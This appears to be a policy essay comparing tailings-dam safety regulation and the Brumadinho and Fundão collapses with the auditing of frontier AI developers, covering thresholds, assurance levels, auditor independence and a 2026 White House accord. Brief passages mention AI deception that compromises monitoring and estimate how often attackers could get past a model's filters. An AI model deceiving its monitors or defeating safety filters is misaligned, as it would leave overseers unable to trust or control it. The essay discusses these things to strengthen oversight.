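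The operator classifies its own dam, and a higher class costs it money. The Standard requires the classification to be "defensible and documented", and a board or senior reviewer examines it, which the Global Tailings Review describes as independent external oversight. But the class the operator chooses determines who reviews that choice. The operator has to appoint a full board only once the dam is classed Very High, and if it settles on High, one senior reviewer of its choosing can examine the decision. Publication is probably the better safeguard. The operator must publish the class and a summary of who would be exposed to a failure, and people in the valley can compare these with what they see around them, which they could not have done with a factor of safety of 1.09.

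The phrase "credible failure modes" is more open to argument. The operator considers only credible ways for the dam to fail, and under the Standard some dams have no credible catastrophic failure modes. If a consultant concludes that the tailings have drained and cannot liquefy, the breach map will show a slump that stops at the fence instead of a flow that reaches a village, and the dam's class could drop from Extreme to Low. The dam would then lose the board and half its safety reviews, which were the best chance of finding an error in the consultant's conclusion.

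The Standard defines "credible" as technically feasible given the materials and the water, regardless of likelihood, so an operator with loose, wet tailings cannot dismiss liquefaction because the calculated factor of safety is high. But somebody still has to judge whether the tailings are loose and wet, and at Brumadinho even the gauges were unreliable. Morgenstern's practice for preliminary designs would mostly solve this problem. In a 2018 lecture quoted by the Global Tailings Review, he said he assumes that any deposit able to liquefy will do so, and designs a barrier to hold it. Classification could likewise start by assuming the full flow, and the operator could reduce it only with a reviewer's written agreement.

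Several participants at the launch of the Standard asked why it did not ban new dams immediately above populated areas, as they said Brazil, China and Ecuador had. The Global Tailings Review answered that it had not aimed to exclude particular technologies, and that governments could decide such matters themselves. That answer is a better defense of allowing upstream construction than of allowing dams above towns. But a ban would not protect people who later moved in below a dam unless the government also controlled building in the valley.

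An operator can legitimately lower a dam's consequence class by reducing the number of people who would be in the path of a failure. Vale, for example, could have moved its canteen and offices without changing the Brumadinho dam. A lower class is a useful reward for moving people, provided the operator doesn't get it by just changing the map of where the tailings would flow.

### Compute and capability thresholds

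AI laws have mostly sorted models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute resembles the height of a dam more than its consequence class. Both can be measured easily before anything goes wrong, but neither shows who would be hurt. Brundage and colleagues accept that such proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also describe how training compute has become a weaker proxy. Early rules concentrated on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, but developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement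 learning, a later stage of training, and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers. A small model trained on specialised data may also be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

One remedy they suggest is to set several thresholds, any of which would trigger an audit. In mining, a dam already comes under the Standard if it is big enough or if its failure would do enough harm. A law could similarly cover any model above a certain amount of compute and any smaller model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

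The capability thresholds in developers' own policies are closer to consequence classes, because they concern the harm a model could do. The resemblance is strongest when testers measure what the model can do with its filters switched off, since a breach analysis likewise assumes that the dam has already failed. Developers' arguments about how strong the filters are then don't affect the class, just as a well-built dam above a town is still classed as Extreme.

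A model's potential for harm also depends on who uses it and what it is connected to, just as a dam's depends on how many people live downstream. A chatbot that gives poor advice about electricity grids is a nuisance, but the same model, with the same test scores, could cause a blackout if it had access to a grid's control system.

The rule on upgrading applies well to models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer can release such a model with moderate safeguards if it has shown that it can add stronger ones quickly. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anybody can download the parameters and the developer cannot retrieve the copies. An open-weight model is like a dam with no room for a berm. By the Standard's logic, the developer should either build it from the outset for the worst technically feasible use or not release it in that form.

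### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for a planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

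Acting on expected danger makes sense when safeguards take time to build. A mining operator gets three years to upgrade a dam after people settle in the valley below. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so if it waits until it can measure the danger, it may start building safeguards too late. The Standard's requirement to plan for the Extreme class before anyone lives downstream rests on the same reasoning.

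But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the same discretion can keep a developer below a threshold. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey in place of tests that had become too easy for its models, and the survey covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A forecast can rest on equally little evidence. The developer would need to say what it expects, by when and why, so that others could later check whether it was right.

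The statement is some evidence that a company will put itself in a higher consequence class even when it has strong reasons not to. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had computing commitments of $895.4 billion, which would make any long pause very expensive. But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so an admission in such a filing may be less of a sacrifice than it seems.

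The duties that follow from meeting the threshold matter more. A dam operator that raises its dam's classification to Very High must appoint a board and hold safety reviews twice as often. These duties are the same for every company that follows the Standard, whereas an AI developer writes both its own threshold and its own duties.

### How closely should an auditor look?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give:

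| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through its programming interface; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Models without their safeguards; decision records, sample logs and staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
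| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

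The levels differ in what an auditor could honestly sign. At AAL-1, auditors might state that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they could say that they had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who assumes the developer is cheating, and it borrows from arms control treaty verification. According to the proposal, only AAL-1 was already achievable in January 2026, and AAL-2 would follow by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

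An assurance level grades the audit rather than the system being audited, so it differs from a dam's consequence class. In mining, a fixed rule links the class to the oversight required. If a failure would probably kill more than ten people, the operator must appoint a board. The AAL proposal mostly leaves open how a system's potential harm should determine its assurance level. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

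That assigns the closer audits by how a company ranks against its competitors. Rank is a poor measure of potential harm when the whole field is advancing. A model eight months behind the leaders may be more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier, yet it would still get the lighter audit. A rule modeled on the mining rules would require AAL-2 for any model that crossed a stated threshold for biological or cyber weapons, even if many other models were more capable.

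The price of an audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo, so a million-dollar AAL-2 audit would cost it less than 0.01 per cent of that quarter's revenue. Qualified people are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. This shortage is a good reason to classify models by potential harm, since doing so would direct those few people to the models where a mistake would be worst.

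### Does AI have a design flood?

A design flood lets an engineer state how severe a flood a dam can safely withstand. AI developers seldom state what their systems are safe against. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' claims about how well their safeguards work are often too vague to verify. A developer that only calls its filters "robust" hasn't specified what they can withstand.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024 for protecting a model's weights from theft. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs up to the most capable states. A developer could specify in the same way which attacks a model's filters should withstand. For example, it could promise that the filters will stop five skilled people who spend 200 hours, with help from other AI models, trying to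 get instructions for a pathogen. An outside evaluator could then hire five such people to test that promise.

Frequency is harder to estimate for attacks on AI models than for floods. Hydrologists can make a rough estimate of the 1-in-10,000 flood from rain and river records, but there is no record from which to calculate an equivalent for attackers. Attackers also search for weaknesses, and when one finds a way through a model's safeguards, others can copy it within hours.

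A model's filters also face many more trials than a dam does. Suppose each attempt to get past them has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The flood formula then applies, with attempts in place of years. The chance of at least one success is 0.2 per cent after 20 attempts, the same as for an Extreme dam after 20 years. It rises to 63 per cent after 10,000 attempts, and users of a popular model could make that many in a day. A safeguard with the same odds per trial as the strictest dam criterion would therefore be far too weak unless the developer also limited how often people could try, for instance by closing accounts after a few blocked requests.

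A developer can state the load without knowing its frequency, which would already be an improvement. The sign-off would name the attacker's skill, time, tools and number of attempts, so anyone relying on it could judge whether real attackers were likely to have more. The stated load would need frequent revision because attackers' tools improve each time somebody releases a stronger model, whereas the Standard requires operators to update their knowledge of the climate at least every five years.

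## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the reviewer

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. In Montana, mine operators pay their review panels, but a state department can reject any member. Most people would call both reviewers independent, although each still depends on the client for something. Independence has at least seven parts, and a client that controls any one of them can use it to get a kinder report:

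| Part | How a client could misuse it | Who has it under the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Pick a reviewer known to be lenient | The operator |
| Payment | Pay too little for thorough work | The operator |
| Scope | Leave out the worst problem | The Standard sets the outline; the operator writes the contract |
| Access | Hold back an awkward document | The operator, which must hand over certain documents |
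| Publication | Keep a bad finding private | The operator, which must summarise the findings of dam safety reviews |
| Dismissal | Replace a reviewer who refuses | The operator |
| Other business | Threaten a bigger contract | Reviewers certify in writing that they avoid conflicts of interest; board members must never have worked on the dam |

The Standard does most about the last part, but still leaves a gap. The rule on earlier involvement doesn't cover the operator's other dams. The written certificate is supposed to cover such cases, but it depends on the reviewer's own opinion of what counts as a conflict. TÜV SÜD was selling Vale other services when it signed for Brumadinho, and it still says that its departments were independent of each other, so it could probably have signed such a certificate in good conscience.

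Selection and dismissal matter most because they determine how much a reviewer loses by refusing to sign. Suppose keeping a client is worth $1 million to a reviewing firm, and an exposed false approval would cost it $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, the expected cost of signing is $200,000, and a firm that cares only about money signs. It would refuse only if the chance rose above 10 per cent, or if the client's future business were worth less than $200,000. A reform can therefore make exposure more likely or make the client's future business worth less to the firm. Few reviewers are this cynical, but an honest one can also drift towards the answer that keeps the client.

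### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such reforms work comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit, because government inspectors were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a looser version of the Standard's rule against consecutive dam safety reviews.

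In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different audit system. Before they began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them that the existing audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

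The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before, while 233, chosen at random, had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, which the researchers had raised money to fill.
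- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the auditors had been making up results. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 93 per cent of readings as within the limit and 73 per cent as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the college staff measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit.

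The figures for all pollutants together, worked out from the study's estimates, are:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Over-limit readings that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |

Under the old system, roughly one in three readings reported as within the limit was actually over it, compared with about one in twelve under the new system. These figures, in the last row, rest on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it. Nobody has a comparable figure for dams or AI models.

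In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and still found higher pollution readings at the factories with assigned auditors. The improvement therefore did not come from using better auditors. The same firm was more truthful when the factory could not choose, pay or drop it, and when somebody might check its work. The existing rotation rule had evidently not been enough by itself to make auditors that honest.

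Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from a truthful report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

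The experiment tested the four parts as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee and invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Some false reporting also continued under the full package. Auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

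### From pollution readings to expert judgement

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and dams and frontier models differ from factory chimneys in important ways. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument. But when two firms calculated factors of safety of 1.06 and 1.3 for the Brumadinho dam, the difference did not by itself show that either was dishonest. Paying dam reviewers according to how well they agreed with a checker could make their reviews worse, because they would learn to predict the checker's opinion. At Mount Polley, such a scheme would have paid the full bonus to successive engineers who shared the same mistaken view of the clay.

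Much of a safety review consists of measurements that can be repeated, such as water pressures, cone tests and a model's scores on a set of dangerous tasks. A second team that reran one in five of an evaluator's tests would catch invented or careless results. For judgements, a checker could ask only whether a competent reviewer could have reached the conclusion by an accepted method. TÜV SÜD's minimum of 1.05 would have failed that test, because nobody has found another project that used it.

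The Gujarat reforms make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't help when an auditor lacks information. Auditors in Gujarat could get the true reading by taking the measurement. At Mount Polley, the engineers had not drilled into a layer of clay, and changing who paid them would not have revealed it, although a fee that covered more drilling might have helped.

Random assignment also needs many interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each will soon review the same developer again and so has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Gujarat factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the audit reports. If nobody can penalise a developer for a bad report, more truthful reports would inform the public but might not lead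 the developer to change the model.

### Remedies for AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in AI auditing. They say that an auditor's fee should never depend on what it finds, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract or its access to the company. They would prefer to move away from having developers pay their auditors, though they leave open what should replace that arrangement. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the market grew much further.

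A fund like the one in Gujarat is the obvious candidate. Each developer would pay into it, and a public body would choose the auditor and pay the fee. At about $1 million for a mid-level audit, two audits a year for six developers would cost about $12 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size. But the Gujarat pool was funded by research grants and lasted two years, so it doesn't show whether an industry would accept a permanent levy. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Even the American reforms that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s left companies paying their own financial auditors.

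The other proposals let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators but limit the damage. One is to standardise the contracts, some of which now keep even the evaluator's name secret. If every contract guaranteed the same access, independence and duty to report, a developer would gain less by shopping around for an easier auditor, though it could still choose the most lenient firm that accepts the terms. It would help to make developers announce a change of evaluator and disclose any recent disagreement, as American listed companies must when they change the auditor of their accounts. Had Vale been under such a duty for its dams, the public would have learned that it had replaced one firm with another and could have asked why.

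Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties publicly and keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers discount an auditor's approval of filters it helped build. The proposal also includes a cooling-off period for staff who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Without one, an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract.

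Their most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would accredit auditors, inspect their work, withdraw accreditation from bad ones and write standards for government approval. Like Gujarat's back-checks, it would make bad audits more likely to be exposed. But developers would still pick their auditors, and the Gujarat results don't show that checks alone are enough.

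Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations, such as METR, that evaluate models, and would benefit if audits became routine. But these organisations would lose clients and staff under the proposal's stricter ideas, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the proposal as a whole.

### Too few reviewers, too many secrets

The shortage of qualified people weakens nearly all of these remedies. In other fields, a client counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to fall below 15 per cent, and ten to stay within 10. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that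 auditors could take on other kinds of work.

Many of the experts also own shares in the companies they would be auditing, and cannot easily sell them while a company is private. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake and require other team members to disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. This seems sensible as long as the lead auditor actually directs the work. If the only team member who understands the subject recently left the developer, an independent signature on the report gives little assurance that the review was independent.

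The audit teams may also have to be large. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

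Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk staff. That would do much to solve the problem of access, but Chiodo worries that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A developer could reduce the risk by rotating the evaluators, but it would then repeatedly lose people who had just learned how the company works.

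Developers' best argument for keeping control of selection is confidentiality. An auditor with full access sees information that a rival would pay a great deal for, and may later work for that rival. A developer might therefore reasonably refuse an auditor chosen at random. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer could also be allowed to strike one name from a list of three before the draw, giving written reasons. This would give it some protection against leaks without letting it choose its reviewer.

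Confidentiality also limits what an auditor may publish. Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Krywko reports that Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Cost is a fairer objection for small developers than for large ones. Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that if audits become too expensive for smaller firms to take part, large gaps will remain in the market, and that expectations should match the risk. Price competition is also a risk. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market has to protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. That had already happened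 in Gujarat, where the going rate for an audit had fallen below the cost of doing one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment on frontier AI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it gives each company four layers of control:

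1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company puts things right.

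The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

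Measured against the seven parts of independence, the accord settles very little:

| Part | What the companies have agreed |
|---|---|
| Selection | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Payment | Not specified, so presumably the company pays |
| Scope | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Access | Not specified |
| Publication | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
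| Dismissal | Not specified |
| Other business | The auditor must be "independent", with no definition |

The accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai calls this a critical gap. Her firm would gain from tighter rules, but the gap is real, since under these terms a developer could hire the consultancy that designed its controls, pay it to confirm that they work, and replace it if it said they didn't.

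The accord lets the developer decide how well its controls must work, much as Brazil's norm left the minimum to TÜV SÜD. If a developer intends its filters to stop 90 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and they do, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if 90 per cent is not good enough. In December the White House described the auditor's task more broadly, as being "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the contracts follow that wording, the auditors may also be able to question the developer's criteria.

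The order of the deadlines makes this harder, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Both sides may therefore agree on the scope and fee before either knows what standards the auditor should test against. A careful auditor would insist on a contract that lets it widen the scope later.

The board committee is the most promising part of the plan because it gives the auditor a route to the directors, which a dam's review board lacks under the Standard. But the companies have promised only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have had about a month by then, compared with METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Unless a company hires its auditor early, its committee will probably hold that first meeting without a substantial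 outside report.

A committee could appoint, pay and oversee the safety auditor as well as receive reports. American law already gives a committee of independent directors these responsibilities for the firm that audits a listed company's accounts. AI developers could adopt the same arrangement under the accord as it stands, without waiting for Congress. Managers with a launch date to meet could not then dismiss the auditor on their own. The directors would still answer to shareholders, who also profit from the launch, as at Samarco. If the committee published the auditor's name, fee and other contracts with the company, outsiders could at least judge how independent the auditor was.

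### When the reviewer works for the government

A government reviewer avoids many of these problems, since a developer cannot dismiss it or offer it a consulting contract, but it still answers to the government. The United States tests AI models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

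The report is not evidence that anyone has altered a test result, and reporting directly to the White House could even speed up a warning about a dangerous model. But the White House has a stake in the results. The president has signed an accord with the developers and praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball, so a finding that one of them had released an unsafe model would be embarrassing. An administration could equally want a harsh finding about a company that had fallen out of favour. Informal reporting may leave no record to show outsiders whether the White House had influenced a finding in either direction.

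The seven parts of independence also apply to a public body, with the government in the client's place. For CAISSI, the important ones are who decides which models it tests, whether it can publish without permission, and who can remove its director. A written reporting line and a fixed term for the director would cost almost nothing.

Having both kinds of reviewer examine the same model may also be worthwhile, because they depend on different people. The White House cannot easily dismiss a developer's auditor, and the developer cannot dismiss anyone at CAISI. If each reviewer approved half of all unsafe models and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only a quarter of them. The benefit would be smaller if they shared a weakness, which they may well do, since both have to ask the developer for access to a model before its release.

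## What a signer risks, and what protects one who refuses

The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful once somebody was likely to check their readings. Many people expect legal penalties to have the same effect on engineers. A firm that could lose a large sum over a false declaration, or an engineer who could go to prison for it, should be slower to sign one. Brazil is the best place to test this idea, because prosecutors there have charged both the companies that ran two failed dams and the firms that certified them.

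### Nearly eleven years to a first conviction

In October 2016 federal prosecutors charged 22 people and four companies over the Fundão collapse, with crimes including homicide, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Brazilian court clears BHP, Vale, and Samarco of charges in 2015 dam*. One of the companies was VogBR, an engineering firm that had declared the dam stable a few months before it failed. The trial judgment, *Sentença* (2024), names a VogBR engineer, Samuel Paes Loures, among those originally charged. The judge acquitted every defendant.

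*TRF6 condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes pelo rompimento de Fundão* (Hapuque, 2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 a panel of TRF6, the federal appeals court for the state of Minas Gerais, unanimously convicted Samarco and three of its former managers but upheld the other acquittals. Samarco's offences were pollution followed by death and damage to conservation areas, according to *Justiça condena Samarco e três réus pela tragédia de Mariana* (Bezerra, 2026). *Unprecedented criminal conviction in the Mariana disaster case breaks mining industry's cycle* (2026), published by Both ENDS, a Dutch campaign group that funds lawyers for the victims, gives the sentences. Two managers received eight years and nine months in prison, and the third a little over seven years. Samarco must pay about €1.2 million, or roughly €63,000 for each of the 19 people killed, and may not take public contracts for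 ten years. VogBR, Vale and BHP remain acquitted, though the prosecutors are considering an appeal.

The Brumadinho case has moved even more slowly. State prosecutors charged 16 people in 2020, but the Superior Court of Justice threw out the indictment because the case belonged in federal court, as *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds* reports. This was partly because the signers had addressed the stability declaration to a federal agency, so lying in it would be a federal matter.

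The federal trial opened on 23 February 2026. Vale, TÜV SÜD and former staff of both face charges of environmental crimes and 272 homicides, according to a notice from TRF6 (2026). In April the Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). In June the court rejected a request by engineers from both companies to stop the proceedings, Correio da Manhã (2026) reports.

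The court is scheduled to question 15 accused people and the two companies between 7 June and 3 September 2027, according to TRF6's calendar, *Testemunhas agosto de 2026 à setembro de 2027* (2026). It is due to question Makoto Namba on 20 August, more than nine years after he wrote that the dam would probably not pass. The judge may then send the case to a jury (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*), so a verdict before 2028 is unlikely.

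About 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD in a Munich court for around €600 million. In May 2026 the court held three days of hearings, mostly to hear its own expert explain Brazilian liability law, which governs the claim. This account comes from the claimants' lawyers, in Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). The court scheduled further hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December, and Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, reported that the engineers who certified the dam would testify. Munich's public prosecutors received a criminal complaint in October 2019 but still have not decided whether to charge anyone, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. They have ten years from the possible offence to bring charges, and the stability declarations date from 2018.

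| Case | The firm that signed | The companies that owned or ran the dam | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundão, criminal (Brazil) | VogBR acquitted | Samarco and three managers convicted; Vale and BHP acquitted | Prosecutors considering an appeal |
| Brumadinho, criminal (Brazil) | TÜV SÜD and its engineers on trial | Vale and its former staff on trial | Questioning of the accused due to end in September 2027 |
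| Brumadinho, civil (Munich) | TÜV SÜD sued | Not sued there | Evidence from engineers and other witnesses |
| Brumadinho, criminal (Munich) | TÜV SÜD and one employee under investigation | Not part of the complaint | No decision on charges |
| Fundão, civil (London) | Not sued there | BHP liable | Second trial, on damages, expected from late 2027 |

No court has yet held a signer responsible for either collapse.

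### Did the threat of prosecution make signers careful?

The dates suggest that the threat of prosecution did little to deter signers before 2019. After prosecutors charged VogBR in October 2016, anyone certifying dams in Brazil could have known that a signature might lead to a criminal charge. TÜV SÜD still signed for Brumadinho in June 2018, and in his email Namba worried about the next day's meeting with Vale.

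An engineer can have more reason to fear an angry client than prison. Suppose he thinks that a weak dam has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing before the mine can drain it, and that a court would convict the signer after one collapse in four. If he signs, his chance of being convicted is 1 in 200, and the conviction would come perhaps ten years later. If he refuses, the client will almost certainly be angry the next morning. Having a regulator check the engineer's calculations within a month would change that comparison much more than doubling the prison sentence.

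Mônica dos Santos, who lost her home at Fundão, told Both ENDS that the Brumadinho dam would never have broken if the convictions had come in 2015. The court convicted managers but left the certifying firm's acquittal in place. The same verdict in 2015 might well have frightened mine managers, but signers would have learned from it that the operator takes the blame.

The arrests that followed the Brumadinho collapse frightened dam auditors across Brazil. Police arrested Namba and another TÜV SÜD engineer four days after the collapse, and although a court released them about a week later, auditors were refusing to sign within weeks.

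### The refusals of 2019

On 8 February 2019, two weeks after the Brumadinho dam collapse, Vale evacuated about 500 people from below its Sul Superior dam at the Gongo Soco mine because the auditing firm Walm had refused to declare the dam stable. This is evidence against TÜV SÜD's argument that a refusal at Brumadinho would not have led to an evacuation. It is not conclusive, because Vale would probably have reacted less strongly to the same refusal before the collapse killed 270 people.

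Operators had to file their next declarations by the end of March. At the deadline, more than 50 Brazilian dams had either no declaration or a negative one, and the national mining agency barred their operators from adding tailings to them. Vale alone reported well over a dozen such dams and dikes.

The dams had changed very little since September, when most of them had passed. Many of the September declarations must therefore have been too generous or many of the March refusals too timid, and there are good reasons to suspect both. Engineers had just learned that a dam with a positive declaration could liquefy without warning, which justified rechecking the strength figures. During 2019 the agency also set a minimum undrained safety factor of 1.3, so an auditor could no longer choose 1.05. A dam with a factor of 1.1 should have been refused in 2018 as well, so refusing it in 2019 was correct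 but late.

But a frightened auditor may also refuse a sound dam, since nobody goes to prison for a refusal. Suppose again that one dam in twenty is unsound. A good auditor refuses nearly all of the unsound dams and none of the sound ones, so a refusal means the dam is dangerous. If a frightened auditor also refuses half of the sound dams, only about one refused dam in eleven is unsound. Regulators would soon stop evacuating valleys on that evidence. Mistaken refusals would also harm the people living below the dams. Families from below Sul Superior spent years away from their homes, and the dam did not collapse.

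A refusal is most useful when the auditor gives a reason that others can check. If the auditor reports that the undrained factor of safety is 1.1 and the minimum is 1.3, the regulator knows what is wrong and the operator knows what to fix. When an auditor simply drops the client, the people downstream can't tell whether the auditor found a weak dam or had a warning from an insurer. The number of dams without a declaration is therefore a poor measure of how well the reviewers were working unless the count separates these two cases.

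### Who stays in the market

TÜV SÜD, which had signed off on the Brumadinho dam, had stopped offering dam safety inspections by 2021, Claims Journal reported. Its departure points to a weakness in heavy liability, which deters rich firms more than poor ones.

Suppose an audit earns $100,000, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a dam the auditor honestly passes will collapse anyway and lead to claims of $600 million. A large firm that could pay the whole sum has an expected loss of $300,000, three times its fee, so it turns the work down. A small firm with $20 million in assets and insurance can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $10,000 and it signs. The operator still gets its signature, but from a firm with fewer specialists.

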